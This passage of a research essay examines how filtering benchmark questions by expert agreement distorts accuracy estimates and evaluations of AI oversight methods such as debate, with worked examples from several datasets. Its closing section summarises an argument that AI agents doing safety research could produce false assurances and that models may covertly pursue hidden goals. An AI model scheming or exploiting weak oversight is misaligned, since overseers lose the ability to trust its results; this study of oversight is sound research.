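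The share of wrong keys can get this high even if question writers rarely make mistakes. Suppose that each of the 70,000 attempts was a separate question, and that every question with a wrong key stumped the models. The 13,000 survivors would then include all the wrong keys, whose share would be 70,000 ÷ 13,000, or about 5.4 times, as high as before. An error rate of 3% to 5% among the attempts would produce a rate of 18% to 29% among the survivors. The later review presumably removed some wrong keys, so the original rate may have been higher.

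In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions with experts, using models as a cross-check. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not settle the other 689. Many of the revisions changed only the explanation given with an answer, which does not affect scores.

Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revisions. Overall accuracy rose by roughly 7 to 10 points, while accuracy on the questions whose wording or answer they had changed rose by 30 to 40 points. For five of the seven models in their results, the ratio of the two increases implies that the changed questions are about 26% of the text-only set. We can use this share to calculate how the models did on the rest, and the table gives the results for those five.

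| Model | Questions left unchanged | Flawed questions, original form | Same questions, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 14% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36% | 14% | 48% |
| Grok 4.1 | 24% | 8% | 43% |

Before repair, the models scored 16 to 29 points lower on the flawed questions than on the others. After repair, every model scored higher on them than on the questions that had not needed repair. Selection on failure would produce this pattern, because a question with a correct key gets into the set only if it is hard, while a question of ordinary difficulty can get in if its key is wrong.

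The table may exaggerate the pattern for two reasons. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as supporting evidence when they repaired questions, which may have shifted some of the new keys towards the answers models tend to give. The unchanged group also includes questions the team could not settle, and some of those probably still have wrong keys.

Repairing the wrong answer keys did not change the models' ranking, and the gap between the best and the worst narrowed from 20.5 points to 19.2. This supports the argument that filtering distorts comparisons between models less than it distorts absolute scores, but it tests only the effect of wrong keys. It does not show how the models would compare on the attempted questions that the filter rejected because some model had answered them.

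### Scores by level of agreement

Research on language offers scores on both agreed and disputed items, which oversight tests lack. Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, studied programs that detect offensive tweets. Five people labelled each tweet as offensive or not, and the majority vote counted as the correct label. The team trained its own classifiers and tested them separately on tweets with each level of agreement. It then had five people relabel each of 1,173 tweets randomly sampled from the test set of Offenseval, a public competition, and calculated how well 81 of the competing systems had done at each level. The scores are F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms.

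| Vote among five people | The team's classifiers | Offenseval systems (average) | Tweets in the Offenseval sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0.860 | 0.915 | 887 |
| 4–1 | 0.768 | 0.817 | 173 |
| 3–2 | 0.574 | 0.656 | 113 |

A unanimity filter on the Offenseval sample would drop 286 tweets, or 24%. The systems' average F1 is 0.915 on the retained tweets and about 0.75 on the dropped ones, a difference of 16 points. Weighting the three agreement levels by size gives an F1 of about 0.876 for the whole sample, so the filter would raise the score by about 4 points. These figures are approximate because F1 scores don't average exactly. If people had disagreed on half of the tweets, with the same difference in F1, the filter would have raised the score by about 8 points.

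Tweets that people disagree about are harder to classify, but their answer keys are also less reliable. The new labels differed from the competition's original ones on 75 tweets, half of which had a 3–2 vote. About a third of the 113 most disputed tweets therefore changed label, compared with fewer than 4% of the others. The two sets of raters had slightly different instructions, which may account for some of the changes. No system could match both sets of labels, which may explain a good part of the fall from 0.915 to 0.656. An oversight test that scored disputed questions against a simple majority vote would have the same problem.

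These systems classify tweets and don't supervise anyone, and the raters were members of the public, not experts. The 16-point gap is a rough guide to how much a weak model's accuracy can differ between agreed and disputed items when nobody adjudicates the disputed ones. It doesn't measure how much assistance would help on either kind of item.

### A pattern that selection may have created

Corrections for filtering often use recorded features of the questions, such as subject or type of wording, to predict which ones experts will dispute. Choi (2026), in *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, gives a reason to be careful about learning those features from a selected set.

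The data are pairs of sentences from two collections, SNLI and MultiNLI. Five people had judged whether the first sentence of each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A later project, ChaosNLI, collected 100 labels for some of these pairs, but only for those on which exactly three of the original five people had agreed. This is the reverse of an expert-agreement filter, since it keeps the disputed items. An earlier study by Choi found that people disagreed more about the ChaosNLI pairs whose second sentence contained words such as "no" or "few", which reverse the usual direction of inference. ("Some dogs bark" implies "some animals bark", but "no dogs bark" does not imply "no animals bark".)

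Choi fixed an analysis plan and then applied the same automatic word-tagger to the sets of about 10,000 pairs from which ChaosNLI had drawn its items. Choi measured the effect with Cliff's delta, the chance that a random item from one group ranks above a random item from the other, minus the chance that it ranks below. It is 0 when the groups do not differ. In the ChaosNLI items, sentences with these words drew more disagreement (−0.284). In the full sets they drew very slightly less, with deltas of +0.032 for SNLI and +0.045 and +0.059 for two parts of MultiNLI. All three are below 0.10, the smallest effect Choi had decided in advance to treat as important.

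The two studies measured disagreement differently, one from 100 labels per pair and the other from five, so Choi compares only the signs and rough sizes of the effects. The earlier result was also sensitive to errors in the tagger. Selection is therefore the most likely explanation for the change, but not the only one. If selection is the cause, a researcher who used the ChaosNLI items to decide which features predict disagreement, then reweighted a full test by those features, would have corrected for a relationship that doesn't exist in the full test.

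### Data that would settle the size of the effect

Researchers could measure the difference in accuracy directly by mixing random samples of the dropped and kept questions and giving them all to the same new overseers, with and without assistance, and to new experts. Adjudicators would decide the correct answers for both samples without knowing which questions the filter had dropped or what the overseers had answered.

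The experiment needs a few hundred questions. Suppose that overseers are right 60% of the time alone and 80% with help, and that one person judges each question in each condition. To measure the difference in uplift between kept and dropped questions to within 10 points either way, at 95% confidence, researchers need about 300 questions of each kind:

2 × (0.24 + 0.16) × (1.96 ÷ 0.10)² ≈ 307

A single answer has a variance of 0.24 at 60% accuracy and 0.16 at 80% accuracy. QuALITY's 883 rejected questions are more than enough. GPQA has only 198 questions in Diamond and 250 outside it, and using all of them would give a margin of about 12 points.

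The usefulness of that margin depends on what share of the questions the filter dropped. Filtering removed 11.6% of QuALITY's questions, so an error of 10 points in the difference changes the estimated uplift on all the questions by only 1.2 points. Filtering removed 56% of GPQA's questions, so an error of 12 points changes the estimate by almost 7. A GPQA experiment would also need to report separately on the questions that experts disputed and those dropped only for being too easy, because the two differences could cancel out in a single average.

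## Whether disputed questions have a correct answer

Adjudicators can recover the missing accuracy by answering the dropped questions only if those questions have correct answers. In medicine this is rarely in doubt, since an unverified patient either has the disease or doesn't. But when experts disagree about a question, one of them may have made a mistake, the wording may allow more than one answer, or the experts may hold different views that no available evidence can settle. These cases need different treatment and have different implications for the target distribution.

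### Why experts disagree

When experts disagree because one of them made a mistake, the question still has a correct answer. For example, one radiologist may overlook a hairline fracture that another sees. Such questions belong in the target distribution, and the remedy for the disagreement is adjudication.

Annotators' slips alone can remove many questions from a test. For *URDUMMLU*, Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) took 17,565 multiple-choice questions from Pakistani school exams that came without answers. Two annotators answered each question, and the team kept it only if both chose the same answer and neither flagged a problem or was unsure. This left 14,459 questions. Of the 3,106 excluded, 1,611 (52%) were dropped because the annotators disagreed about the answer, 1,247 because the question was flagged, 243 because an annotator was unsure, and five because they had only one annotation.

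The annotators disagreed on 10% of the questions that both had answered without raising a problem. Two people who are each right about 95% of the time, with independent errors, would disagree about that often, so slips could explain all 1,611 disagreements. Since an examiner also presumably had an answer in mind for each question, most of the disputed questions probably have a correct answer.

When a question is worded vaguely, two experts can give different answers without either being mistaken. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, turned search engine questions into claims, which people checked against Wikipedia. For 15% of the claims, some passages supported the claim and others refuted it, because the answer depended on something like place or time. "The legal drinking age is 18" is true in the UK and false in the US.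 A vote between experts would pick one country arbitrarily, so the test's builders should add the missing condition or drop the question. But if the test is meant to represent the questions people really ask, it should include vague ones, and the best response may be to ask which country the person means.

Unclear instructions to the raters have the same effect. Choi checked an automatic word-tagger by labelling sentences by hand. The hand labels matched the tagger's on 13.5% of sentences when there was no written definition of what to label, and on 87.5% of a new sample of 200 sentences when there was one.

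Choi then read the 25 sentences on which they still differed. The tagger had failed on about 15 of them. In the other ten or so, the disagreement was about words such as "only", whose classification linguists dispute. Correcting the tagger or the instructions would not settle these cases, and an answer key would give just one side's answer. Researchers can leave such questions out and narrow their claims to match, or score them in some other way.

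Sometimes a correct answer exists but the experts can't see it. Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, studied street scenes in which annotators had to say whether a figure was a person. A blurred shape either is a person or isn't, but the picture may not show which. They measure ambiguity as:

1 − (1 − u) × |2y − 1|

Here u is the share of annotators who can't tell, and y is the share of the others who answer yes. If two of ten can't tell, six say yes and two say no, the ambiguity is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Removing the most ambiguous figures from the test set improved a pedestrian detector's results on every measure. It also removed a disproportionate number of people standing partly behind other objects, whom a car still needs to detect.

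With open-ended answers, experts can seem to disagree when they don't. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist sorted every pair of conflicting answers into types. Two of the types were answers that meant the same thing and correct answers that differed in detail. Excluding questions because of these two types of disagreement would serve no purpose.

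Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, compared some of these causes on 29,511 cases in which physicians judged whether an AI's reply met a stated criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. For a subset, other physicians had recorded what kind of uncertainty the user's question involved. The judging physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguous, 13.4% where the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Perhaps medical uncertainty made little difference because physicians can agree that a question is open and that a good reply should admit it.

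However, this classification explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion predicted disagreement only slightly better than chance, with an area under the curve of 0.58. This suggests that reweighting on recorded features of the questions may do little to correct a filtered score.

### How often adjudication settles a dispute

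In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021), two separate panels of three radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays for six findings. When members of a panel disagreed, they exchanged anonymous comments online and read the image again. They resolved 88% of their disagreements within two rounds.

Readers can resolve a disagreement and still be wrong. Comparing the two panels shows how often they reached the same conclusion. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 means no reliability and 1 means perfect agreement.

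| Finding | Two single readers | Two panels, majority vote | Two panels, after discussion | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 | Easy to overlook |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 | Where to draw the line |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 | Where to draw the line |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.61 | What the cloudiness represents |
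| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 | Hard to see |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 | All of these |

Disagreements about fractures looked like slips, because once one reader pointed out a break, the others almost always accepted it. Discussion also raised agreement about fluid in the lungs, but agreement there remained low. For the other findings, discussion changed agreement little or made it slightly worse. On one image, the two panels each discussed a possible collapsed lung and settled on opposite answers. A team that adjudicates disputed questions could therefore give some of them to two panels working separately, and treat a question as still disputed if the panels reach different answers.

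Results are similar for exam questions written by experts. When Zhai and colleagues revised Humanity's Last Exam, experts repaired 62% of the questions that had not passed the first check and left the other 38% unsettled. Two teams proposed repairs independently, a third group chose between them, and repairs could not change what the question was meant to test. Some questions stayed unsettled because experts still disagreed, but others needed outside references or required expertise that the team lacked. The team also attempted repairs only in mathematics, the sciences and computing. For these reasons, 38% probably overstates the share of flawed questions that have no answer.

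AI models are not yet an easy substitute for the experts. *Theoria* (2026) describes a system for checking written reasoning and reports nine cases in which the system certified an answer that the exam's answer key contradicted. A panel of four AI judges considered each case under two conditions. The judges consistently sided with the system in two cases and with the key in one, and reached no consistent verdict in the other six.

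Discussion did least to raise agreement on judgements about research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals, with four researchers on each. They scored alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. A researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the researchers in the other pair 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards, both close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose only for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and that rise could be chance because there were only about 70 comparisons at each stage.

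Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model classify the main cause of 129 disagreements:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| The proposal's text was confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how well a proposal answered its prompt | 5% |
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
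| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| Other | 19% |

More care or clearer writing could remove the causes in the first four rows, which account for 37% of the disagreements. The 23% that come from different expectations have correct answers, but finding them would require running the experiments. The 21% that come from different weights may have no correct answer. The researchers also had only about ten minutes per proposal (90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion for every 15), and a commenter on a forum post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

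Adjudicators therefore need to be able to answer "no correct answer". In the invented test of 1,000 questions, suppose they find that 20 of their 50 disputed questions have no correct answer. About 100 of the 249 disputed questions would then have none, and accuracy is defined only for the other 900 questions. If overseers are right on 60.7% of the disputed questions that do have answers, as before, their accuracy on the 900 is about 70.2%. Researchers can report that figure along with the share of questions it leaves out.

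### Scoring without a single correct answer

The simplest way to keep a disputed question is to use the majority's answer as the key, but the key then depends on a narrow vote for many questions. In *AI-assisted assessment of bowel preparation from patient-generated images for pre-procedure triage*, all three raters agreed on only 480 of 1,018 images, and a two-to-one vote decided 536. Pandita and Homan (2026) object that such votes hide minority views.

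Researchers can instead compare the overseer with the full range of expert answers, for example by picking an expert at random for each question and counting how often the overseer gives the same answer. Suppose a test has 80 settled questions, on which every expert gives the right answer, and 20 disputed ones, on which experts split 70 to 30 between two answers. An overseer gets 75% of the settled questions right and guesses on the disputed ones.

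| Scoring rule | Expert | Overseer | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the disputed questions | 100% | 75% | 25 |
| Use the majority's answer as the key | 94% | 70% | 24 |
| Match a randomly chosen expert | 91.6% | 70% | 21.6 |

Experts score 91.6% on the last rule because two of them agree on a disputed question only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The gap then measures how much better an expert predicts another expert's answer than the overseer does, rather than how much more experts know than overseers. It can be negative. An overseer who always gave the majority's answer on disputed questions would match a random expert 70% of the time, 12 points more often than another expert would, without knowing any better who is right.

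Borgohain and Mariathas report that agreement between models and physicians on HealthBench ranges from 55% to 75%, and so does agreement between physicians. The near-zero gap between the two doesn't show that the models judge medical replies correctly.

Another method asks the overseer for the probability that a randomly chosen expert picks answer A. The penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if the expert picks A, 0 if not). If 70% of experts pick A, the average penalty is 0.21 for an overseer who says 70%, 0.25 for one who says 50% and 0.30 for one who says 100%. This method rewards overseers for recognising a dispute, but it still tests their knowledge of expert opinion.

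Researchers can also score everything separately against each expert's labels. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should ask before acting, reports a rank correlation of −0.758 between two measures of the agents' behaviour when a strict automatic rule is used for scoring. Correcting the scores with one reviewer's labels changed the correlation to −0.212, and using the other's changed it to −0.394. With only one set of labels, readers could not have seen how much the result depended on the reviewer.

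TASTE uses one researcher's opinion as its answer key. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals if a researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They also limited how often each proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They kept all 92 without requiring anyone else to agree with the key. The majority view of the researchers in the other discussion pair supported the key on 63 pairs and opposed it on 16. These researchers split evenly on six, and the other seven had no usable comparison.

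On average, the other researchers matched the key 77% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time. The other researchers' answers did not decide which pairs stayed, so they are close to fresh raters. But the team checked its confidence and score rules by measuring how much the rules raised agreement with these same researchers, so 77% may be slightly too high. Baig and colleagues think their method of comparison lowers the figure slightly.

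If each pair has a truly better proposal, and researchers are equally accurate and err independently, 77% agreement implies that each is right about 87% of the time. If neither proposal is truly better, 77% is only the rate at which one researcher's taste predicts another's. The data can't show which is the case. However, Fable 5's score hardly depends on whose answer to a disputed question counts as correct. On the 79 pairs where the other researchers had a majority view, it matched the original key 62% of the time and that majority 59% of the time.

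### The research tasks that most need oversight

AI developers hope to hand over a growing share of AI safety research to AI agents. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that this could produce convincing but wrong assurances of safety, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The research has to end in an estimate of how likely it is that the next model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal. Nobody can measure this directly, so people must judge how much indirect evidence counts, such as experiments on weaker models.
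2. These judgements have no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. On some of them, human judgement is systematically wrong.
3. Agents that learn from human approval will therefore make the mistakes that people are least likely to notice.
4. In most fields, later experiments expose such mistakes. Here, a mistake might come to light only after a developer had deployed a dangerous model.
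5. Methods such as debate break a hard question into smaller ones and assume that a person can judge each of these clearly and correctly. Some of the smaller questions will still divide experts.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that breaking up a question helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it unclear how often this is true in safety research. They also point to the aether, a substance that 19th-century physicists widely believed must carry light waves, although there was no evidence for it. An expert-agreement filter applied at the time could have kept a question about the aether and marked the wrong answer as correct.

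An expert-agreement filter may remove the kind of question that oversight methods most need to handle. If so, debate's results on stories with an agreed answer would be weak evidence about whether it helps people weigh conflicting evidence about a model's goals.

The usual reply, which is also the reasoning behind sandwiching, is that researchers should first show that a method works where the answers are known, since a method that fails on settled questions gives little reason to trust it on disputed ones. This is a good reason to start with filtered questions, but a much weaker reason to expect the same benefit on disputed ones, because debate's lead varied widely even between benchmarks that have answer keys.

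Bowkis and colleagues partly agree with the reply, since most of the experiments they propose need tasks with a known answer. They suggest using either sandwiching itself, which tends to favour questions on which experts agree, or research projects that finished after the model's training data ends. With the projects, the answer key comes from what the project found, so experts need not have agreed beforehand.

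Experts and overseers could predict the results of experiments. Researchers could then keep every question and report accuracy separately for those on which the experts agreed and those on which they split. The results would settle disputes about how well a technique will work, but not about which of two projects matters more. For disputes of the second kind, researchers could still measure only how closely overseers match the experts.
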